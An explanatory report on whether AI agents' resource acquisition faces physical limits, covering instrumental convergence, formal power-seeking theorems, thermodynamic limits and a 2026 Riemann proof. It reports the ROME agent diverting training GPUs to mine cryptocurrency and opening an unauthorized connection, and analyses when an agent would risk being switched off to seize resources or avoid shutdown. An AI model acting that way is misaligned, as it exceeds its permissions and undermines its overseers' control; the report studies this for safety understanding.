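# Whether resource acquisition by advanced AI agents has physical limits

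## What it means for an agent's growth to have a physical limit

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence, resource acquisition means gaining control of energy, matter, space or computing hardware as a means to some other goal. Many writers expect capable AI agents to do a great deal of it. They reason from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones. LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a web forum about AI and rationality, gives the example of an observer who cannot tell whether a machine is trying to make paperclips or diamonds but can still guess that it will try to get more matter, energy and computation.

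An agent's growth can become a loop in which it gathers energy and matter, builds computers with them, and uses what it computes to gather more. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, described a similar loop for whole civilizations. He expected it to produce exponential growth until it reached the limits of physical law and technology or changed into another kind of growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a nearer-term version in which AI systems direct workers and then robots, industry grows, and the extra energy and computing power are used to improve AI.

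A simple equation gives a first idea of how an agent's growth would stop at a limit. Exponential growth follows dA/dt = rA, where A is, say, the amount of computing power and r is the growth rate, so A grows faster as it gets larger. Subtracting a term to put a ceiling K on A gives dA/dt = rA − rA²/K. When A is a thousandth of K, the new term reduces growth by a thousandth, which is too little to notice in measurements of the curve. At half of K it reduces growth by half, and at K growth stops. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) uses this equation to show how an apparently endless exponential can turn out to be the lower part of an S-curve. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weak evidence about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

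Ord also distinguishes a limit on how far growth can go from a limit on how fast it can go. If each cycle of the loop takes at least a month and adds ten percent, growth settles at ten percent a month, but the level it eventually reaches remains an open question. He adds that growth may stall long before it reaches any ultimate limit. For instance, even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits.

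### Bits, joules and entropy

A bit is the information in one choice between two possibilities, usually written 0 and 1. Eight coins in a row have 2⁸ = 256 arrangements of heads and tails, so they can hold 8 bits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd applies the same rule to any object, so an object with N distinguishable states can hold log₂ N bits.

An operation is one elementary step performed on bits. If a coin represents a bit, turning it over is the operation NOT, which anyone can reverse by turning the coin again. Setting the coin to heads, whatever it showed before, is an irreversible operation, meaning that its input can't be recovered from its output. This operation erases a bit. Lloyd explains why physicists care about the difference. The microscopic laws of motion do not lose information, so whatever information a computer discards has to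 go somewhere, and if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it comes out as heat.

The numbers soon get too long to write out, so this report uses powers of ten. For example, 10³ is a thousand, 10¹² is a 1 with twelve zeros, and 10⁻³ is a thousandth. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, or one order of magnitude, and dividing one power of ten by another means subtracting the exponents. This notation can make huge differences look small. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* compares a typical hard disk of its day, at 10¹² bits, with Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe, 10⁹⁰ bits. By that estimate, the universe would hold as many bits as 10⁷⁸ of those disks, although the exponent 90 is only seven or eight times 12.

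A joule is a unit of energy, about the amount needed to lift an apple by a metre. Power is energy per second, and one watt is one joule per second. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the human brain, which runs on roughly 20 watts, with the megawatt-hours of electricity that go into training large AI models. One megawatt-hour is 3.6 billion joules, enough to run a human brain for nearly six years.

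Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what is known about it. Physicists write S = k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant; dividing S by k ln 2 gives the entropy in bits. Eight coins shaken in a closed box have an entropy of 8 bits, since any of 256 arrangements may have come up. If the coins are laid out all heads, their entropy is zero. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, so a computer that erases its random bits must transfer their entropy to something else. The heat sink is the surroundings that finally receive the computer's heat, such as the air, a river or the night sky.

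Heat Q entering a sink at temperature T raises the sink's entropy by Q/T, with T in kelvin, the scale that starts at absolute zero. One joule released into a room at 300 kelvin adds 1/300 of a joule per kelvin of entropy. The same joule adds a hundred times as much to a sink at 3 kelvin, which is close to the temperature of the radiation that fills empty space today. A computer with a cold heat sink can therefore get rid of the same entropy with far less heat.

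Negentropy is the difference between the maximum entropy a system could have and the entropy it has, and erasing bits uses it up. Eight coins that all lie heads up have 8 bits of it. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) state in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that one bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error. In their example, an ideal engine running between two bodies at different temperatures powers the erasing. Suppose the bodies are metal blocks at 400 and 200 kelvin, and each needs 1,000 joules to warm by one kelvin (about a kilogram of aluminium). The engine can run until both blocks reach 300 kelvin. Their total entropy will then have risen by 1,000 × ln(300² / (400 × 200)), or about 118 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase about 10²⁵ bits. The blocks still have all the energy they started with, but on their own they can't power any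 more erasure. An agent with plenty of energy could therefore still run short of the means to compute.

### Speed, memory and the total over all time

A physical limit on computing may mean any of three things. A rate limit caps the operations per second, a storage limit caps the bits a machine can hold at once, and a lifetime total caps the operations it can ever perform. Lloyd explains the first two: "Energy limits speed. Entropy limits memory." The lifetime total also depends on how long the machine can keep running and, for irreversible operations, on how much negentropy it can obtain. For example, a laptop with a full battery and no charger can perform only a limited number of operations before the battery dies, however fast it is.

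An agent could also, in theory, have no limit on the total number of operations it performs and still stop doing anything new. For example, a computer with three bits of memory and no outside input has only eight possible states, even if it can run forever without using up any resources. Since each state determines the next, the computer must return to an earlier state after at most eight steps, and it then repeats the same cycle forever. More memory can make the cycle much longer, up to 2ᴺ steps for N bits, but the computer still eventually repeats itself.

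In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman find a mathematical solution in which a civilization performs infinitely many computations on a finite supply of energy, under certain assumptions about how fast a system can shed heat. With a finite supply of information, however, only finitely many of those computations are distinct. They doubt that the civilization could even repeat computations forever, because a being with finite memory has to erase old memories to take in new ones, and erasing uses energy.

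Whether endless repetition counts as endless growth depends on what one wants to count. Computed content is whatever a computation produces or runs, such as proofs, stored data, simulated worlds and simulated minds. Physical limits apply to the underlying bits and operations regardless of what they represent, so a proof and a string of random digits of the same length take the same amount of storage. Sandberg therefore leaves the meaning of the bits out of his calculations. He also sets aside what he calls software limits, such as problems too complex to solve and the difficulty of writing correct programs, which can stop a machine even when it has spare energy and memory.

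### Law, cosmology and engineering

Some limits follow from laws that physicists have tested for a century or more, including the conservation of energy, the second law of thermodynamics, quantum mechanics and the speed of light. The speed of light alone rules out indefinite exponential growth. The matter within reach fills a sphere whose radius grows no faster than light travels, so it increases at most with the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, calculate that an economy growing by 2 percent a year would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size after 100,000 years. In that time, nothing sent from Earth could get much beyond the Milky Way.

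Current physics might be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this objection, but they reasonably reply that new theories have mostly refined the old ones and have tended to narrow the range of what can happen. Relativity, for example, rules out motions that Newton's mechanics permitted, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can know or control on small scales. This track record makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that new physics will offer a way around the limits.

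Other limits depend on an assumption about cosmology as well as the laws of physics. Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* derives a limit on the total amount of future computing from the observation that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, each observer has a cosmological horizon, a boundary beyond which events can never affect that observer, and only a finite amount of matter and energy lies inside it. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* presents the physicist Raphael Bousso's argument that a positive cosmological constant, the simplest explanation of the acceleration, limits the number of bits available to any one experiment even if space is infinite.

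The horizon exists as long as the ratio of pressure to energy density in whatever dominates the universe stays below −1/3. For a cosmological constant, the ratio is −1. If it rose above −1/3 and stayed there, the horizon argument would fail. In either case, the speed of light keeps an agent's holdings finite at any given time, but whether they stay below a fixed limit forever depends partly on what dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, will do.

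In practice, people run into limits of engineering and cost, and predictions based on these limits have often been wrong, some too pessimistic and others too optimistic. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes a pessimistic one from chipmaking. Lenses cannot focus light of 193 nanometres to a spot much smaller than 69 nanometres, so it seemed that such light could never print transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers went on to use it for chip generations labelled 45, 22 and finally 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the masks so that the blurred image came out right. The law of diffraction still held, but the prediction had wrongly assumed that the mask had to look like the image it printed. The industry's own roadmap was too optimistic about processor speed, predicting 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation when engineers achieved only 3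 to 4.

### Finite, and small enough to matter

A physical limit can be real but too distant to matter in practice. Markov notes that Lloyd's bounds would leave room for 150 more years of Moore's law, the doubling of computing power about every two years, and Krauss and Starkman put the cut-off at 600 years. The industry's estimate in 2014 was 10 to 20 years. Markov writes that some limits are "hopelessly loose and can be ignored". *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economics, similarly argues that people who cite physical limits as an objection to very fast growth seldom work out how much growth those limits would permit.

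But fast growth can reach even a distant limit soon. The time needed is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the limit and current use, divided by the growth rate. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) applies this formula to energy demand and finds that, at 1 percent growth a year, humanity would need 3,000 years to use the whole output of the Sun. At 15 percent, which the paper takes as typical of AI infrastructure, the formula gives 200 years. That is very short for a gap of thirteen orders of magnitude, though the paper overstates the change for this limit when it describes millennia collapsing into decades. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) considers a much nearer limit and argues that heat will become the main bottleneck for AI within decades, provided that computing keeps growing exponentially. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition,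 and Ord's point about early stalls is a reason to doubt it.

Each claim about a limit must therefore be tested on whether the quantity is finite and whether its limit is low enough to affect what an agent could do. Eight cases, each involving a different quantity, illustrate both tests.

- For a machine told to prove one theorem, it is the amount of computing that the goal itself can use.
- Data centres on Earth come up against the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one random bit releases on average.
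- With reversible computers, which can undo every step, the thing to find is how little heat they can release and what they pay for it in time and memory.
- Computers in orbit depend on the power they can collect from the Sun and the heat they can radiate away.
- A one-kilogram computer is subject to the Margolus-Levitin bound on how many distinct states it can pass through in a second, and to the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold.
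- Expansion to other galaxies turns on the mass of the reachable universe, the part that something leaving now at up to the speed of light could ever arrive at.
- A civilization that waits for the universe to cool is trying to raise its lifetime total of operations.
- For simulated minds and worlds, the quantity is the number of them that all these limits leave room for.

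## A machine told to solve one mathematical problem: does it need unlimited resources?

In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain points where a function called zeta equals zero all lie on one straight line. If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the prime numbers stay close to the pattern that mathematicians expect. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with a thought experiment in which engineers give a machine the single task of proving the hypothesis. The machine works out that bigger computers could search through possible proofs more efficiently, so it turns the Earth into computers. In a later version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, recounted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the machine uses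 up the whole solar system.

The story is interesting because the goal is modest. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible has an obvious reason to keep collecting metal. But a proof is one finite object, and the job seems to be over once it exists. If even this goal leads to unlimited resource acquisition, very few goals avoid it.

### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. A day later the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in a joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). The work took about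 six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge admits he does not yet understand all the arguments.

One mathematician and one company's AI solved the problem in some weeks, which refutes one idea in Minsky's story, that the hypothesis might be too hard for anything smaller than a planet-sized computer. The argument about motives still stands, because nobody gave Claude the proof as its only goal, to pursue at any cost, along with the means to take over power stations and factories. Minsky's machine would also have had to decide how much hardware to gather before it knew how long the search would take. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

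Yudkowsky takes the proof as a warning about capabilities. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can conclusively test, including building better AI. Understanding AI considers this possible but suggests that such skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Their dispute is about how capable AI systems are becoming, and it doesn't settle how much hardware a capable system would take.

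Hardware alone would have been a poor way to find the proof. Suppose a machine tries every possible text, shortest first, and checks whether it is a proof. There are 2ⁿ texts of n bits, so every additional bit of length doubles the work. At 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates. A computer 10¹⁵ times as powerful would get 50 bits further in the same time, or about six characters. The search in 2026 succeeded because Alpöge and Claude had good ideas about where to look. A capable machine would presumably see this and look for better methods before it started using up the planet's resources, although finding better methods also takes computing.

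### Why a modest goal might lead to unlimited demand

The case for unlimited demand starts from an observation by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, quoted on LessWrong. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), so having more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro listed resource acquisition among the "basic AI drives", tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers counteract them.

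Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. His version is the instrumental convergence thesis, that many agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals because those goals are useful. He pairs it with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Without the orthogonality thesis, one could hope that a machine like Minsky's, intelligent enough to rebuild the Earth, would also be too wise to do so just to prove a theorem.

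Under the argument so far, an agent has a reason to want more resources only until it has enough. Bostrom gives two reasons to think it may never have enough.

Acquiring resources could come to require very little effort. An agent able to build a self-replicating space probe would need to launch only one successfully, and its copies would then spread and gather resources without further effort from the agent. Even resources of very little value would then be worth collecting. An agent that cared only about events on its home planet could still use distant matter to compute better plans for the planet, or to defend it.

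The other reason is that the machine can't be certain it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines an agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that each clip meets the specification. Each further test would make success slightly more probable. If the agent maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), any gain is better than none, so it keeps testing and keeps acquiring resources for more tests. A machine with a finished proof is in the same position, because there is always some chance that a step is wrong or that its memory is faulty.

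In Bostrom's example, the agent keeps acquiring resources only if doing so has no relevant downside and no other action has higher expected utility. He also accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to expand using few resources, or that faces rivals of similar power. Impatience would not stop the agent, because an agent that cares less about the distant future discounts the resources it will gain then and what it will give up then to get them equally. By "unlimited" Bostrom means that the goal sets no limit, since he expects the accelerating expansion of the universe to end the process eventually.

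According to LessWrong, showing that an action would help an agent is not enough to predict that the agent will take it. The action must also be better than the alternatives. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but we shouldn't expect travellers to buy it when someone else sells one for $400. Acquiring more resources is such a general strategy that it probably passes this test for most goals. Turning the Earth into computers is a specific plan that requires vast resources, and there are less demanding alternatives, such as renting computing time or consulting number theorists.

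### What a formal model proves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the informal argument into mathematics. In their model the universe consists of n regions, and each region i is in some state sᵢ. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and picks an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions are available there. Actions change the region's state, and they may use up resources or produce new ones. Eventually the agent halts, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final states:

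U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent always follows a strategy with the highest possible utility, U. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there, as a paperclip maker might be indifferent to a forest.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" defines a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in a region that leaves the agent with everything it started with and something extra. Building solar panels is an example, since they eventually return more energy than it took to make them. Let u be the best score the agent could get elsewhere without taking anything from region i. The main theorem shows that if the agent is indifferent to region i, and a cheap lunch there would supply the resources for a strategy elsewhere that scores more than u, then every optimal strategy takes something from region i. A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the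 region. If the region's best and worst states differ in value by Δuᵢ, the agent still takes something as long as the outside strategy scores more than u + Δuᵢ.

A toy universe illustrates the theorems. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X. The agent can get one unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, but this permanently turns the cell into an X. It can use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Burning cells uses up order, much as erasing bits uses up negentropy.

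Suppose the agent cares about region A, which starts as 0000, and is indifferent to region H, which starts as 0101. Without touching H, it can score 2 by burning two cells of A to change the other two. If it burns all four cells of H, it can change every cell of A and score 4. Every optimal strategy therefore burns all of H. If people lived in H, an agent that valued their region at less than 2 points would still take something from it.

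If A starts at 1110 instead, the agent needs only one unit of energy. It burns one cell of H, changes the last 0 and reaches the highest possible score. Some optimal strategies also burn the other three cells and others leave them alone, because burning them doesn't affect the score. The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from H. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, and in the toy universe this holds when the goal requires more work than the agent has energy to do. A machine that needs one proof looks more like the agent facing 1110.

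These results depend heavily on several assumptions. Resources never harm the agent, and because only the final state counts, the agent has no reason to save time or effort. Other agents appear only as predictable parts of a region. Everything in the model is finite, so endless acquisition cannot occur in it. The agent also already knows the best strategy, which the paper concedes is close to assuming that it is omniscient. An omniscient machine would know the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the start and would have nothing to check afterwards. The model therefore leaves out the two motives that matter most in Minsky's story, the wish to think faster and the wish to be more certain. The paper suggests that extending the model to agents with limited reasoning might reveal incentives to acquire computing power, which is probably right, but the theorems do not establish it.

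The model is more useful for rebutting the common reassurance that powerful AI would leave the Earth alone because space has so much more energy. An agent that can use both sources has no reason to choose between them. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, about what six human brains use, and holds about 10⁸ joules more in plants and other living matter. Anyone claiming that an indifferent agent would ignore this energy would have to show that taking it uses more resources than it yields.

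### When one more unit stops being worth having

To include the drawbacks and risks of acquiring resources, let R be the number of units of some resource, such as days of work by a large data centre. A counting goal, like making paperclips, has value R, so twice the resources give twice the value. A bounded goal has a maximum value. A simple example is 1 − 2⁻ᴿ, where 1 stands for complete success. This curve describes repeated checking if each new test halves the remaining chance of an error. After R units, the next unit adds 2⁻⁽ᴿ⁺¹⁾ to the value.

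| Units already held | Gain from one more, counting goal | Gain from one more, bounded goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| 19 | 1 | just under 10⁻⁶ |
| 39 | 1 | just under 10⁻¹² |
| 99 | 1 | just under 10⁻³⁰ |

If the agent with the bounded goal loses a millionth of the value of complete success for each unit it acquires, it stops at 19 units, because the twentieth would add slightly less than a millionth. If the loss is 10⁻¹² of that value, it stops at 39 units, and at 10⁻³⁰ it stops at 99. Reducing the loss by a factor of 10²⁴ therefore raises the number of units it acquires only about fivefold. If the loss is exactly zero, it never stops, which is the case Bostrom describes. The agent with the counting goal values every unit equally, so if one unit is worth more than the loss from acquiring it, and that loss stays the same, the agent takes all there are.

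The downsides of acquiring resources deter an agent only if they matter to its goal. A machine whose only goal is a proof is indifferent to the electricity bill and to any harm it does to people, except where these make failure more likely. Risk is therefore a more realistic limit. Suppose an attempt to gain more resources has a probability p of losing everything, perhaps because people notice and switch the machine off. The attempt is worthwhile for the machine if (1 − p) times the value of its position after success is greater than the value of its current position.

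This makes even a counting agent cautious about small gains. If it has a million units, it should refuse a one-in-a-million risk of losing them to gain one more. But if it could double its holdings, it should accept any risk below one half. An agent with the bounded goal and 20 units should refuse a one-in-a-million risk of losing them to double them, since it is already almost certain to succeed and would lose that near-certainty along with the units.

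The chance of success does not always level off so quickly for a bounded goal. Nobody knows how hard a proof is to find until someone has found it. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing adds five percentage points to the chance of success. Going from a billion units to ten billion then helps as much as going from one to ten, and when the machine has R units, one more adds about 0.022/R. If a unit must add at least a millionth to the probability of success to be worth acquiring, the machine now stops at about 22,000 units instead of 19. If the threshold is 10⁻¹², it stops at about 22 billion instead of 39. The goal is still bounded, because the probability of success cannot exceed 1, but it could justify acquisition on a planetary scale if acquiring resources involved little enough effort and risk. This seems to be the strongest case for Minsky's worry, and it applies much more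 to searching for a proof than to checking one.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independent checking programs accepted the proof in November 2026, one in just under 28 minutes and the other in a little over 3. The faster program comes with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. If three checkers each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing an error, and their faults were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in a billion. More hardware would do little to resolve the remaining doubts, such as whether the formal statement in the code correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. People have to read the code to judge that, and the joint statement reports that specialists in Lean and number theory had done so.

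The Lean and Mathlib communities stopped when the proof met four criteria: the statement was right, the code compiled, the code proved that statement, and the checkers accepted the result. A machine could have a similar stopping rule. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisfice" for accepting any option that is good enough, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention satisficing agents as a possible way to avoid unlimited resource acquisition. They also see a flaw, because a satisficing agent could build a second machine that maximizes without limit. That would reliably produce a good enough result, and nothing in the agent's goal rules it out.

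### What the critics dispute

Philosophers who doubt the instrumental convergence thesis mostly accept that resources are useful but dispute how much follows from that. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI agent could also have several goals. Minsky's machine is an extreme case because it has only one.

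Thorstad's main target is the theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. He argues against Benson-Tilsen and Soares in a longer version of his paper. Turner and colleagues shuffle the values that an agent might place on different outcomes. Suppose that shutting down leads to one outcome, staying on gives a choice of two others, and the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the best outcome requires staying on. Similarly, under most shuffles the best outcome is in the larger set of options, so they conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down.

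The theorem is about keeping options open, and Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that this leads to accumulating resources at the expense of others. He also doubts that counting shuffles of an agent's values can predict its behaviour. He imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the agent's world, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same count, most agents would go in and stay. If that prediction is right, adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, then the number of options is a poor guide to behaviour. Real agents also don't get their values by shuffling. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that one could swap those two values on paper is no evidence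 against this.

These are good objections to counting possible values. They are weaker against Omohundro's observation, which depends on what energy and matter can do rather than on such a count. Thorstad would presumably reply that the observation supports only the weakest of his three claims, and he is right about that.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, partly agrees with Turner and colleagues. He finds that superintelligent agents may have some bias towards choices that preserve their options. But such a bias is different from a determination to make those options as secure as possible, and disempowering humanity might close some options, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. A mild preference for having more computers might lead Minsky's machine to rent some, but only a very strong one would make it take over the Earth.

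In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and measures the agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent that maximizes expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes will prefer a situation that widens this range in every direction, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. Extra energy or computing might widen the range in this way, though Tarsney regards the link with resources as an idealization.

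Real choices usually widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about in some ways and narrow it in others, and then the thesis may not predict what the agent will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second kind lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first kind, because it can then avoid the bad outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither kind is simply more power than the other, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

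The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney allows for exceptions where seeking power has serious drawbacks or where the agent can already expect to do very well without it. A machine with a bounded goal and a checked proof is such an exception. A machine with a counting goal and no rivals is close to the opposite extreme. Tarsney expects the thesis to be fairly uninformative in a world of many competing agents, where any bid for power is risky.

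### What AI agents have done

To support his case, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. The exchange shows that the model understood the instruction better than a crude maximizer would, but it is weaker evidence of how an agent behaves when it has tools and nobody is asking it about ethics.

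One case of unrequested resource acquisition occurred during the training of ROME, an AI agent for software work. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the agent, describes how the cloud company Alibaba's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal networks and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital money through large amounts of calculation. The team at first suspected an ordinary fault or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with records of the agent's activity. The alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

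The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors assigned to its training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened an unauthorized connection to a computer outside the system. Neither action was part of its tasks or necessary to complete them. The agent was undergoing reinforcement learning at the time, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The report describes the incidents as "instrumental side effects" of using tools under this training. The team then built training examples in which the agent has similar opportunities but acts safely.

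This is real evidence that an agent can take computing power nobody offered it. Its weight is hard to judge because the report gives no figures for how often the mining occurred, how many processors it used or what it earned. The report also includes no comparison of goals or training methods that could show what caused the mining, and it identifies no goal that the money would have served. An agent following the plan in Minsky's story would keep the proceeds, use them to buy or seize more hardware, and use that hardware to get further with its task. The report describes no such sequence, and for the developers the mining was a loss because it took computing power away from training.

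Several explanations would fit, including that the agent reproduced a pattern of commands from the code it had learned from. LessWrong describes another that requires no planning, in which a system happens to do better after getting more computing power, and training then strengthens whatever behaviour came before. Resource acquisition would then be a habit, which could still grow as training continued. To support this explanation, the team would need to show that mining was followed by higher rewards, but the account gives no sign that it was.

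Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is closer to Minsky's set-up. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had been asked to settle the hypothesis and could not, but had found a new related result. *How the one-half result was found* (Anthropic, 2026), an annotated transcript, follows one of the agents that Claude directed during the attempt. The agent worked for 3 hours and 34 minutes and used its tools 53 times, without making any network calls. It concluded that the approach it had been given did not work, then used the same mathematical object differently, which produced the result. Afterwards Claude offered to write up the findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them.

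A machine in Bostrom's example would have acquired more resources to run more tests on the remaining doubt. Claude passed it to a person, who could settle it with fewer resources. But this was one session, and nobody had deliberately given Claude an opportunity to take extra hardware, so it doesn't establish what the same model would do if it had one. ROME took hardware with no visible plan for using it, while Claude pursued a very hard goal and made no visible attempt to get more hardware. Planned, open-ended acquisition would combine taking hardware with pursuing a hard goal over a long period, using each gain to obtain the next.

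## Data centres on Earth: the energy cost of erasing information

Most of the computing power that an AI agent could rent or seize today is in data centres, which turn practically all the electricity they draw into heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that some of this heat is unavoidable, because erasing a random bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat on average, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the heat sink. This minimum, known as the Landauer limit, restricts how many bits an agent on Earth can erase per second, because its power supply is finite and the planet can shed only so much heat.

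### Deriving the limit from one molecule in a box

A single gas molecule in a box can store one bit. The box is in a room at temperature T and has a partition down the middle. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means following a procedure that leaves the molecule in the left half, wherever it started.

Before the erasure, the molecule is equally likely to be on either side. That makes two possible arrangements, so its entropy is k ln 2. Afterwards there is only one, and the entropy is zero. By the second law, the entropy of the room must rise by at least as much as the molecule's entropy fell. Heat Q raises the room's entropy by Q/T, so Q/T ≥ k ln 2, or Q ≥ kT ln 2. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules (2.9 zeptojoules).

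Mechanics gives the same answer. After the partition is removed, a piston moves slowly in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. A molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V on the piston. Adding up the work as the volume halves gives kT ln 2, and all of it enters the room as heat because the molecule's energy stays the same.

The process also runs backwards. Someone who knows that the molecule is on the left can put a piston on the empty side and let the molecule push it, which turns kT ln 2 of the room's heat into work. Repeating this cannot power an engine forever from the room's heat alone, which the second law forbids, because the operator has to record which side the molecule was on and must eventually erase the record, which uses up the work gained. Anyone who could erase random bits using less energy than the Landauer limit could therefore build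 a perpetual motion machine.

Some philosophers of physics, including John Earman and John Norton, object that arguments of this kind are circular, because the limit is derived from the second law and then used to defend it. This is a problem for anyone trying to prove the second law, but the limit holds if the law is true, and physicists have been testing the law since the nineteenth century.

### Measuring the heat of one bit

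A team based in Lyon first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe the experiment in detail in *Information and thermodynamics*. The team put a silica bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide in water and switched a laser beam between two spots 10,000 times a second. The light held the bead at one spot or the other, so its position stored a bit. At full laser power, the bead would jump between the spots on its own only about once every 50 minutes.

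To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser so that the bead could jump easily, then moved the container so the water dragged the bead towards the spot representing 0. They then stopped the container and turned the laser back up. A camera recorded the bead's position about 500 times a second, which let them calculate the heat from the drag. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times, with equal numbers of starts from 0 and 1. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat fell and then levelled off at kT ln 2.

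The bead ended up at 0 in at most about 95 percent of runs. An unreliable erasure removes less than one bit of entropy, so the minimum heat is lower. If the erasure succeeds with probability p, that minimum is kT[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which at p = 0.95 is 71 percent of the full limit. Most failures happened while the laser was being turned back up, so the team counted successes just before that step, when the success rate for strong pushes reached 100 percent. They measured only the heat from the drag, and estimated from simulations that the remaining heat was about a tenth of the limit.

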